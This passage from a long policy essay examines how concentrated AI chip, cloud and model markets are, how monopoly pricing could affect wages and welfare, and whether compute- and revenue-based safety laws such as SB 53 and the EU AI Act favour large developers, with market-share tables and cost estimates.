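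Forethought admits that a single project could reduce race dynamics and leave more money for safety and security, so anyone who fears both rogue AI and concentrated power faces a tradeoff. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging rival teams to make a race safer, but a merged team would also be more useful for staging a coup.

All the same, people who hold these views could agree on several measures:

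- Governments and armed forces could buy AI from several independent developers. This would give smaller developers more business and limit the damage that one developer's compromised models could do.
- Governments could encourage different companies to own different layers of the AI stack. Forethought calls this "vertical disintegration" and wants it because it spreads decisions among more people, while antimonopoly writers want it because it makes it harder to shut out rivals.
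- Developers could have to tell outside auditors and legislators from all the major parties what their best models can do and who is using them.
- The law could protect whistleblowers. Whittaker wants employees to be able to report harmful products, and the same protection would make a plot harder to hide.
- Companies could have strong independent boards and security rules that bind even their most senior executives.
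- Governments could tax AI revenue progressively and use some of the money to keep people working in important industries, as Kulveit and colleagues propose.

Kulveit and colleagues regard direct limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps. The more money such limits cost companies, the more reason companies have to evade them, and a country that adopted them on its own could fall behind others. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

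### Whether the overlap is only verbal

The two groups of writers have taken little notice of each other. Forethought's references include a guide to section 2 of the Sherman Act and a RAND study of whether foundation models are a natural monopoly, but nothing by the AI Now Institute or the Open Markets Institute. Kulveit and colleagues note that the debate often focuses on AI concentrating power in a few people's hands, but for this they cite the economists Korinek and Stiglitz and no antimonopoly campaigners.

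The AI Now Institute's warning about the owners of highly capable AI is close to Forethought's starting point. But AI Now also views AGI as a mythology, and anyone who shares that view has little reason to plan for a coup that depends on superhuman AI.

A skeptic could therefore say that antimonopoly writers and Forethought share only a vocabulary. By concentrated power, antimonopoly writers usually mean companies that overcharge customers, starve newspapers of revenue and lobby against regulation, while Forethought means the end of constitutional government. Creating ten competing AI companies could fix the first problem completely and leave the second almost untouched, if each chief executive had sole command of their company's best models.

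This objection goes too far when applied to Forethought's argument. Ten such companies would still be safer than one, because each would have nine rivals with similar models and a reason to expose it. Market concentration helps make exclusive access possible, so a policy that kept several developers close to the frontier would reduce the risk of a coup even if its only aim were to lower prices. Forethought also shares the AI Now Institute's concern about single points of failure, since an army that relied on one supplier would have the same security flaws in all its systems.

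The objection is stronger against Kulveit and colleagues because, in their account, competition is a large part of why AI replaces people. If a court split one AI-run company into five, each would have the same reason to replace its staff, and might do so faster than a monopolist that could afford to keep them.

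## How concentrated AI is and whether it will last

The antimonopoly argument depends on a few companies controlling AI and continuing to do so. If new rivals can keep entering the market, many of the harms it describes should shrink on their own, and there is less reason to put antitrust ahead of policies against rogue AI. Economists have good reasons to expect only a few winners, at least among the most advanced models. But the ranking of the leading models keeps changing, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen sharply. How concentrated AI is, and whether that will last, also differs a great deal between layers of the AI stack.

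### Why economists expect a few winners

A foundation model is expensive to create but much cheaper to offer to one more customer. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that this pushes the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, where one company can supply the market more cheaply than several.

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 a year per user to run. The table shows the developer's average cost per user in the first year.

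| Users | Training cost per user | Running cost per user | Total per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $100 | $5 | $105 |
| 100 million | $10 | $5 | $15 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $5 | $6 |

A developer with 100 million users could charge each of them $20 and make $500 million in profit. A newcomer with 10 million users and an equally good model would lose $85 per user at that price, or $850 million in a year. It could survive only if investors believed it would grow.

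This advantage depends on low running costs. If each user cost $100 a year to serve, the total costs per user would be $200, $110 and $101, so the smallest developer would pay about twice as much per user as the largest, not 17 times as much. Vipra and Korinek say that a single answer costs little, but that the total cost is harder to analyze. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, mentions an informal estimate that running ChatGPT might cost more every week than the whole of GPT-4's training did. If that is typical, having many users matters less than the first table suggests and cheap access to data centers matters more, which would give the advantage to the companies that own the cloud.

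General-purpose models also bring economies of scope. The same model can plan a holiday and check computer code, so a developer that succeeds in one industry can enter another at little extra cost. Having only one developer would keep total costs lowest, because rivals duplicate each other's training, but that developer could overcharge everyone. Vipra and Korinek expected one or a few companies at the frontier and lively competition behind it, where older chips and less specialized engineers are good enough.

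In 2023 they thought a leading AI company could stay ahead only by spending heavily on research, marketing and distribution. If models became able to improve themselves, a lead could become more durable, but only for companies that spent even more in advance. Self-improvement is a less remote possibility now that developers use AI in their own research.

A company can also protect its position by operating in several layers, which economists call vertical integration. Microsoft's investment originally made it OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Google designs chips, runs a cloud and trains models. Both companies also put models into their office software, and in 2023 both planned to charge businesses $30 per user per month for the AI features. A start-up with only a model depends on its competitors for computing power and customers. Integration can also lower costs and improve products, so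 it isn't always easy to tell whether a company added AI to its email program to improve it or to shut out rivals. Vipra and Korinek compare the problem to Microsoft's bundling of Internet Explorer with Windows 95.

Azoulay and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking who profits from an invention that others can copy. Following the economist David Teece, they look at whether inventors can keep their knowledge to themselves and at who owns the "complementary assets" needed to turn it into a product. Patents protect AI models poorly. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models today, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Secrecy works better, but know-how spreads as engineers change jobs.

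Complementary assets are harder to copy. Azoulay and colleagues list six: computing infrastructure, the ability to serve a model to customers, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and user feedback. They note that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market for synthetic insulin more than two decades after key patents expired. In AI, they expected incumbents to confine newcomers to the application layer, much as smartphone makers confine outside developers to their app stores.

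That prediction has held up only partly. OpenAI and Anthropic started without a cloud business or an office suite, and both build frontier models. But they got much of their computing power through deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Their success suggests that a newcomer can reach the frontier with help from a large technology company, which is less encouraging than if they had reached it alone.

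Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open models might be a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to weaken its rivals. Meta was the obvious candidate when they wrote. By late 2026 the best open-weights models came from Chinese companies, so customers who want an alternative to the American giants depend on the Chinese companies continuing to release their models.

### What a monopoly could do to wages and prices

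In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) work out what could happen if one company did win. They model a country that imports all its AI from a single foreign supplier and has two sectors. Firms in sector B (roughly, call centers) can replace their unskilled workers with AI, while firms in sector A (roughly, care homes) can't. Sector B has many firms selling slightly different products, and new firms can enter. The supplier charges sector B firms a usage fee for each unit they produce and an access fee for using AI at all.

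When the firms in sector B adopt AI, their unskilled workers have to find jobs in sector A. Each additional worker there adds less output than the one before, so wages fall. This is the first harm, and it can happen even if AI is cheap.

In this model, a small rise in the price of AI doesn't lead employers to rehire these workers, because each firm either automates completely or not at all. The usage fee raises the price of sector B's products, the access fee reduces the number of firms and the variety they offer, and the money goes abroad. Workers who have already lost income now also pay more for what they buy. Athey and Scott Morton call this combination "double harm".

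They express the effect on the whole country as a product of three ratios:

*W*<sub>AI</sub>/*W*<sub>0</sub> = (*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>AI</sub>)<sup>α</sup> × (*F*/(*F* + φ))<sup>α/(σ − 1)</sup> × (*Y*<sub>AI</sub>/*Y*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *W* is welfare, or real income, and the subscripts mark the cases with and without AI. Sector B's cost per unit is *m*, which includes the usage fee. Each firm's fixed cost at home is *F*, and the access fee is φ. Households spend a share α of their income on sector B, σ measures how readily they switch between its products, and *Y* is national income relative to prices in sector A.

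If α = 0.5 and σ = 3, and cheap AI cuts unit costs by 30 percent with no access fee and no change in national income, welfare rises by about 20 percent. Now suppose the supplier raises its fees, so that unit costs are only 15 percent lower than before AI, the access fee equals a quarter of each firm's fixed cost, and national income is 5 percent lower. The three ratios become 1.085, 0.946 and 0.95. Their product is 0.975, so the country is 2.5 percent worse off than it was without AI, even though its unit costs are lower. These numbers are invented, but they show how a supplier could take more than the whole benefit of AI.

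The supplier usually raises its fees until firms would be just as well off without AI. If the government caps one fee, the supplier raises the other, so Athey and Scott Morton suggest regulating both. The effect on workers is less clear, and unskilled wages may rise, if sector A needs skilled and unskilled labor in nearly fixed proportions.

The assumption that AI profits leave the country is realistic for most of the world. It is less realistic for the United States, where many of the shareholders live and the government can tax the companies. But Athey and Scott Morton say the assumption may also approximate a country whose AI profits don't circulate widely. The assumption of a single supplier matters more. The model shows why a monopoly would be harmful, but it doesn't show whether one is likely.

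It also doesn't settle whether expensive AI is bad for workers. Lehr and Restrepo (2025) find that a company that cared about welfare as well as profit should price AI closer to what it costs to supply. One that put stable employment first should charge more than the profit-maximizing price in the short run, especially if its AI could displace low-income workers. A high price can protect jobs if it delays automation, but it helps people who have already lost theirs much less. Restrepo sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

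### Market shares by layer

Public data on AI markets is patchy. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) gives Nvidia's share of chips, measured by computing power. The best-known estimates of market share among business customers come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and the best-known estimates for chatbots come from Similarweb, which measures web traffic.

Synergy Research Group estimated that spending on cloud infrastructure reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Amazon had about 27 percent of the market, with cloud revenue of $46 billion, and Microsoft had about 20 percent, with Azure sales running at $133 billion a year. Google had 16 percent, up from 13 percent a year earlier.

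The table counts only the largest firms, so each HHI is a minimum, to be compared with the US merger authorities' threshold of 1,800.

| Market | Date | Largest shares | HHI of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by computing power | January 2026 | Nvidia over 60% | 3,600 |
| Cloud infrastructure, by spending | Third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 27%, Microsoft 20%, Google 16% | 1,385 |
| Language models, by business spending | December 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 |
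| Chatbots, by website visits | January 2026 | ChatGPT about 65%, Gemini about 21% | 4,700 |

**Chips.** Nvidia's share alone puts the HHI at twice the threshold. Google and Amazon account for most of the rest, but they designed their chips largely for their own data centers, so a developer that wants to buy chips outright has fewer alternatives than the table suggests. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Nvidia's top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-center revenue between 2024 and 2026. Several of the biggest buyers are designing chips to replace Nvidia's, and they have the money to weaken its position.

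**Cloud.** By the merger authorities' measure, the cloud market isn't highly concentrated. If, besides Amazon, Microsoft and Google, seven providers had 5 percent each and an eighth had the remaining 2, the HHI would be 1,564. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) found that the big three's combined share rose only from 61 to 63 percent in two years, and their shares in the table also add up to 63. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) gives 67 percent for the second quarter, possibly because it defines the market differently.

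Anthropic and SpaceX joined Synergy's list of the top ten cloud providers in the third quarter of 2026, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had joined earlier. But a company doesn't have to be very large to make the list. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* reported that CoreWeave was earning just over $1.5 billion a quarter at the end of 2025, or about 1.3 percent of the market.

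Cloud sales leave out the chips that companies keep for themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that the largest cloud and internet companies own most of the world's AI computing power. At the end of 2025, the four biggest owners were Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, and Google had the most because of the chips it designs itself. Meta sells little cloud computing and so hardly appears in Synergy's figures, yet it can train a frontier-sized model whenever it likes. Ownership is probably a better guide than cloud sales to who can build advanced AI.

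Menlo's estimates of business spending on AI models show how little an HHI can reveal about competition. In 2023 OpenAI had 50 percent of that spending, Anthropic 12 percent and Google 7 percent, for an HHI of at least 2,693. Two years later the HHI was nearly the same, even though OpenAI had lost almost half its share and Anthropic had overtaken it.

ChatGPT has been harder to displace among consumers. Similarweb put its share of visits at about 87 percent in January 2025, when the HHI was about 7,600. ChatGPT lost more than 20 points over the next year, mostly to Google, which can promote Gemini through its search engine and phones. Counts of website visits leave out phone apps and assistants inside other software, so they may understate the share of companies with products of their own. Both sets of model figures are about a year old, which is a long time in this market.

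### Falling prices and changing leaders

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today will cost about 8 cents in a year. In one faster example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

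A customer who is happy with last year's abilities therefore has little to fear from a monopolist. But lower prices don't prove competition, because monopolists also cut prices when their costs fall, though usually by less than competing firms would. In the standard textbook case, with a straight-line demand curve, a monopolist passes on only half of any saving. To tell whether competition is driving prices down, economists would need to know developers' profit margins on each model. Epoch AI's estimate also tracks the price of a fixed level of ability, while the frontier keeps moving. The estimate is consistent with Vipra and Korinek's prediction of fierce competition over older abilities and much less over the newest.

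The changes at the top of the rankings are better evidence. On October 28, 2026, Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first overall, though only selected users had access to it. Three weeks later, it ranked the newer Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. As a coding agent, Neon performed about as well as Fable at half the cost per task. A developer can't charge whatever it likes when it loses its lead within weeks and faces a rival at half the price.

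But new companies rarely overtake the leaders, even though new models frequently overtake old ones. Vipra and Korinek named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the leading developers in 2023, and the same three companies were still trading the lead at the end of 2026.

Open-weights models limit what the leaders can charge, because customers will pay a premium only for abilities that the open models lack. The strength of this limit depends on how far the open models trail the best ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the gap was about three months on average, and the best open models were still some months behind in late 2026. A short delay matters little to a company that wants to summarize documents, but it matters more to a software company whose competitors have the newest coding agent.

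People have been predicting that open models would catch up since at least May 2023, when a leaked Google memo argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat". The memo pointed to small models trained on the output of large ones. Vipra and Korinek cite later research that found these models copied the larger ones' answers to common questions but lacked their range of abilities. Developers can also stop releasing open models. Wheeler, the former FCC chairman, has warned that technology companies tend to use openness to grow and then close their systems, according to PYMNTS.

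None of this restrains the leading companies unless customers switch. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. New models gained users quickly, but their usage leveled off within weeks. Some took users from competitors, while others mainly attracted new demand. Many applications used several models at once. Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, also found that the leading models and developers changed often, and that open models were much cheaper than closed ones of similar ability.

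These studies fit a market somewhere between an unbreakable monopoly and one in which every model is interchangeable. Customers still use the expensive closed models, which they would have abandoned if they cared only about price and test scores. Fradkin concludes that developers can keep some pricing power because their models differ. The customers in these data probably switch more readily than most, since OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy. A hospital that has connected one model to its records and spent months testing it will be slower to switch.

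### Contracts for computing power and data

Long-term contracts could make the market less open than it appears from these figures. In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total. In return they received shares or rights to future revenue and, in some cases, exclusivity or a say in the developer's decisions. The developers agreed to spend much of the money on their partners' cloud services.

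Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in an AI developer, which spends $3 billion of it on the cloud company's services. The investor gets a $4 billion stake for $1 billion in net cash plus the cost of providing the computing. An investor without a cloud business can't make the same offer so cheaply.

The FTC's staff worried that the deals could make computing power and engineers harder for other companies to obtain, make it expensive for a developer to change providers, and give the cloud companies confidential technical and business information about developers that also compete with them. The report didn't find that any partnership had broken the law.

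The developers have since become less dependent on a single partner. OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing power from Amazon, despite its history with Microsoft. According to Synergy data reported by TechInsights, OpenAI was itself among the fastest-growing smaller cloud providers by the end of that year. The leading developers now have enough bargaining power to make the cloud giants compete for their business. A start-up with $50 million lacks that power, and it is the kind of company antitrust authorities would want to keep in the market.

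Data contracts may exclude small developers more firmly. As copyright owners objected to AI companies' unpaid use of web text, the largest developers began signing licenses with news publishers and online forums. Christian Peukert, writing in ProMarket, argues that only a few companies can afford the lawyers, auditors and payments these deals require. Some licenses are exclusive, and others have the same effect because they give one developer better terms or earlier access. A contract covering decades of news reports could deprive every other developer of that archive for years.

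A start-up can't solve this problem by buying one good dataset, because data goes out of date. In an experiment Peukert and his colleagues ran on news recommendations, personalization stopped improving click-through rates after a day and a half without new data on what readers had clicked. News is an extreme case, but other models also need current information. Peukert expects a market in which a few large AI companies buy from a few large publishers. Independent journalists and small forums would get little, because they can't negotiate such contracts.

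He proposes a license set by law that would let any qualified developer train on copyrighted web material for a regulated fee. Larger companies would pay more in total, and a public authority or collecting society would distribute the money. This would help small developers if the fee grew with their use of the data, but a high flat fee would recreate the problem.

Licensing will matter less if courts decide that training on copyrighted work is generally fair use, because a small developer then won't need a license for text it can lawfully collect. It still won't have the private archives, emails and search histories that large companies own. Data is therefore a barrier for small developers, but the size of that barrier is unusually uncertain, and one court ruling could change it more than years of antitrust enforcement.

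### What a crash would do

Share prices fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5 percent on November 5, according to The Next Web, and the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash could increase corporate power by letting the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

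Wheeler compares AI to the American railroads, which went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Fortune (2026) reports that railroad spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5 percent of the economy. The trains kept running after investors lost their money, but financiers such as J. P. Morgan later combined many bankrupt lines into larger systems.

The AI boom differs in who is paying for it. Fortune notes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon financed much of it from their own profits, although investors have recently taken less comfort from this. Companies with large profits from other businesses can survive several bad years in AI. A developer or chip-rental company that depends on new investment can't, and if it failed, other companies could take over its customers, engineers and data centers. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*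 likewise argues that the cloud companies can absorb losses now and still profit in the long run.

A crash would also weaken merger law when it was most needed. US law can allow a company to buy a competitor that would otherwise fail, if no less harmful buyer is available. In a general collapse, the giants might be the only bidders left. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Matthew Sherer worries that the government could bring about the same result by rescuing the largest technology companies, and he wants policymakers to prepare to refuse such bailouts.

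A crash might not leave the giants with everything. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, on Princeton University's CITP Blog, is pessimistic about consolidation but suggests that open-weights models could survive a crash and support later innovation. Used chips might also become cheap enough for newcomers. Some dominant companies would suffer badly, including Nvidia, which has the strongest position in the AI stack but depends on its customers continuing to build data centers.

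On November 20, 2026, two weeks after the Nasdaq's fall, Anthropic completed its $93.5 billion share offering. Investors were still willing to finance an independent developer, at least a very successful one, so that autumn wasn't the crash that Wheeler describes. Wheeler's warning would become more urgent if they stopped investing while the giants' other businesses stayed profitable.

### Which layers are likely to stay concentrated

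A few companies are likely to keep control of advanced AI chips for years, because the chips are expensive to design and the industry depends on TSMC's factories and Nvidia's software. Nvidia could lose ground, but mainly to Google and Amazon, so its decline would shift power to other giants. Ownership of computing power also looks likely to stay concentrated, because keeping up takes tens of billions of dollars a year. Total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a company that stopped buying chips while everyone else continued would lose more than two-thirds of its share in 12 months.

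The cloud market is somewhere in between. Newcomers can enter it and large developers can bargain, but the three leaders' combined share has stayed about the same for years. Models behind the frontier are contested by any standard. A handful of companies compete on frontier models, and it is very hard for anyone else to join them. Applications are open to many more companies, though Google and Microsoft have an advantage wherever they control the software people already use.

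The antimonopoly case is strongest for chips and computing power, where a few companies have lasting control. Competition is most intense among frontier developers, who release rival models weeks apart. That is good for customers, but in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, close rivals have the least room for safety precautions. Frontier AI may therefore be too concentrated for antimonopoly campaigners and still have too much competition for people worried about loss of control.

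### Rivalry and political power

Competition among three or four giant companies can lower prices without reducing their political influence. In *AI's railroad to corruption*, Ethan Zuckerman compares the power of today's largest AI infrastructure companies to that of the wealthy businesses that corrupted American democracy in the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century. The railroads of that period also competed, and some fought ruinous price wars.

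Joint lobbying is easier when an industry has only a few companies. Suppose blocking a new tax would save the AI industry $3 billion. Three equal companies would each save $1 billion, so each would have a good reason to help pay for the campaign. If there were 300 equal companies, each would save only $10 million and might leave the work to the others. Vipra and Korinek describe Google, Microsoft and others pressing the European Union to put legal duties on businesses that use general-purpose models rather than on the companies that make them. Athey and Scott Morton warn that concentrated ownership, even by domestic companies, could make AI profits harder to tax.

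Rivalry helps when the companies want different things. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block dangerous models, while OpenAI has proposed a testing system without that power. A legislator who hears both can learn the weaknesses of each plan, which would be harder if one company employed most of the experts. Governments can also turn to another supplier if one threatens to withdraw its services. Neither benefit helps much where the companies agree, such as on taxes, copyright and permits for data centers.

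An industry with many members can still have strong political influence, as the lobbying by doctors' groups shows. If frontier developers keep undercutting one another, critics concerned mainly with prices should be fairly satisfied, but those who object to the companies' influence over governments will also want limits on lobbying, public experts who don't depend on the industry, and taxes that the companies can't easily negotiate away.

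## Evidence on whether safety rules concentrate markets

The markets for chips and computing power became concentrated for reasons other than safety rules, and it is unsettled how much such rules would add to that concentration. No country has run a full licensing system for AI models, so much of the evidence comes from other industries. The rest comes from a few new laws and one improvised episode in Washington.

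### Privacy law, websites and apps

The best-measured case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that regulators began to enforce in May 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's global revenue. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examines the suppliers that websites use for advertising, hosting and audience measurement. A visitor's browser contacts these suppliers directly, so an outsider can see which ones a site uses. Throughout 2018, the researchers browsed more than 27,000 popular sites while appearing to be in France.

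One week after enforcement began, the number of links between sites and suppliers had fallen by 15 percent, and concentration among the suppliers, measured by HHI, had risen by 17 percent. In advertising, links fell by 24 percent and concentration rose by 25 percent. Sites tended to keep Google and Facebook and drop smaller suppliers.

By the end of 2018, both overall figures were back where they had started, though advertising was still 6 percent more concentrated. The effect may have been temporary, but Johnson and colleagues point out that sites had been adding suppliers for years, so some of the recovery was probably growth that would have happened anyway. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Sites may have noticed this, so a strictly enforced law might have had a longer effect.

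The concentration came from websites' choice of suppliers, not from compliance costs bankrupting small suppliers. A site that could be fined for its supplier's mistakes had a reason to prefer a well-known supplier. The same could happen in AI. Exempting small developers from every rule would spare them compliance costs, but a hospital that was liable for the model it used might still choose Google over an exempt start-up.

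Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied the same law's effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Most of the departing apps had few users, but the fall in new apps mattered more because nobody can tell in advance which app will succeed. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

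These numbers probably don't apply to frontier AI, though they would be alarming if they did. An app can cost a few thousand dollars to make, so a few thousand dollars of legal work can be enough to stop it. A frontier model costs many millions. The app study is a better guide to rules that apply to everyone who builds a product on top of a model. It's a good reason to keep catastrophic-risk policy away from the application layer, where most start-ups are.

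### Drugs, banks and aircraft

Drug law, unlike privacy law, requires companies to get permission before they sell a product. In *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990), Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA regulation badly reduced the research productivity of smaller American drug companies but hardly affected that of the largest. The largest companies benefited overall, because the sales they gained from weaker competition were worth more than what the rules cost them. This is almost exactly what Stigler's theory predicts, and it is the strongest historical evidence that licensing would entrench the leading companies.

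The drug comparison has two weaknesses. Drug companies must run long clinical trials, which account for much of the cost of a new medicine, and nobody has proposed anything so slow for AI. The FDA also reviews every new drug, including those from tiny companies, whereas most proposed AI rules cover only large developers.

Founders opened more than 100 new American banks a year before the financial crisis of 2008 and almost none in the years after it, when regulation became much stricter. In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), the Federal Reserve economists Adams and Gramlich modeled bank entry using data for 1976 to 2013. They found that at least 75 percent of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, because low interest rates and a weak economy had made banking less profitable. Anyone who only compared bank openings before and after the crisis would have blamed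 regulation for the whole decline. People could make the same mistake with an AI law if few new frontier developers appear after it passes, since the price of chips could be what kept them out.

Aviation provides much less evidence. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft's design and its manufacture separately, and suggests that an AI regulator could similarly control training, the release of weights and access through an API. Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make most large airliners. But a new airliner costs billions of dollars to develop even without certification, so we can't infer the effect of certification from the number of manufacturers. The same is true of nuclear reactors, which need separate approvals for construction and operation. These systems do suggest that the number of approvals matters, because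 a developer who needs permission to train, to release and to publish weights could run out of money while waiting for any of the three.

### Who the AI laws cover

The first AI safety laws are much narrower than drug or banking regulation. The table shows the main tests for whether the heaviest duties apply under three of them.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
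| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | None | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

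None of these laws makes a developer wait for approval. The EU threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest, and the European Commission can also add models below it. California also places some lighter duties, including incident reporting, on developers that meet the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold.

Congress might adopt the same revenue threshold. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House draft from June, would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

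The $500 million threshold in SB 53 came partly from Anthropic, a company it covers. Anthropic says it proposed an early version of the exemption to protect start-ups, and that harming them would make no sense because tens of thousands are its customers. That is believable, but the few start-ups that train rival models are its competitors.

Frazier (2026) notes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute that such exemptions free them from the burden. He wants lawmakers to look less at the text of a bill and more at what happens to companies under it. The GDPR research suggests watching whether large customers begin to demand a published safety framework from every supplier, because an exempt developer would then have to write one anyway.

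### What compliance costs

Public estimates of compliance costs mostly concern ordinary AI products, not frontier models. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission considered a typical "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, worth about €170,000. It estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. A small company without a quality-control system would also have to set one up, which would cost far more.

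A rough calculation shows how different the proportions are for large models. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second if the developer gets 40 percent of its rated speed. A training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations therefore takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, which cost roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs roughly $140 million.

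| | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the run | $14 million | $140 million |
| Ten compliance staff at $200,000 each | 14% | 1.4% |
| A $20 million testing program | 144% | 14% |

The true percentages are lower, because developers also spend money on researchers' salaries and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final run. A ten-person office is a small expense for a developer that can afford a model above the American threshold, but still a noticeable one for a developer just above the European threshold. A serious testing program could double the latter's costs.

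SB 53 is probably close to the ten-person case, or below it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before California required one, so for them the law mostly made a voluntary document binding. That is unlikely to change anyone's market share. The EU's duties are heavier and have no revenue exemption, so Europe is the better place to look for an effect. But the Commission only gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, so nobody can measure an effect yet.

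### Frontier models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a training figure that undercuts much of this arithmetic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, and that many used considerably less. The figure also covers the later stages of training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

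Under SB 53, a "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anthropic said most of that year's Claude models were below this threshold, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The law's duties to publish information about each new frontier model therefore wouldn't apply to most of them. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer because of its largest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that "most" means the Fable and Mythos models could be above the threshold. According to the 凤凰网 report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the threshold had also left the July attack on Hugging Face outside the rules.

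A fixed threshold also goes out of date, as Kapoor and Narayanan warned. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, lowering the threshold tenfold, from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as Anthropic has proposed since June, would offset about 27 months of progress. If AI systems doing AI research doubled the pace, the same change would offset about 13 months.

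How lowering the compute threshold affects competition depends on whether the law also has a revenue or spending threshold. With a compute threshold alone, a tenfold cut extends the law to any developer that can spend $14 million on a training run, which includes many start-ups. With both, the cut extends it to more models from the same few companies, because the revenue or spending threshold still limits which developers are covered. Lawmakers can therefore lower the compute threshold without covering start-ups, as long as they leave the other threshold unchanged.

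But exempting developers below a financial threshold has become riskier. When frontier models seemed to need billions of dollars, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue looked harmless. Kaplan's figure implies that training some frontier models takes less than about $140 million of computing. Reproducing one would also take skilled staff, data and many experiments, but a developer might manage it while staying exempt even under Anthropic's own proposal.

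BackslashN concluded, more pessimistically, that an international agreement based on monitoring large chip clusters might fail because small ones would soon be enough. Nesov was less worried because the most dangerous abilities might still require more compute than small clusters could provide.

A threshold based on capability would avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan thinks the idea is useful but incomplete because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A capability test would also treat start-ups and large companies the same if their models were equally capable, which would be fairer to the public but harder on new entrants.

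McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes its training is more efficient. He admitted it can't see its rivals' figures. If he is right, Anthropic has asked for a rule that would cover more of its own models and might cover fewer of its competitors'. A cynic could reply that Anthropic already does most of what the rule would require, so the extra cost would be small.

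### The licensing episode of 2026

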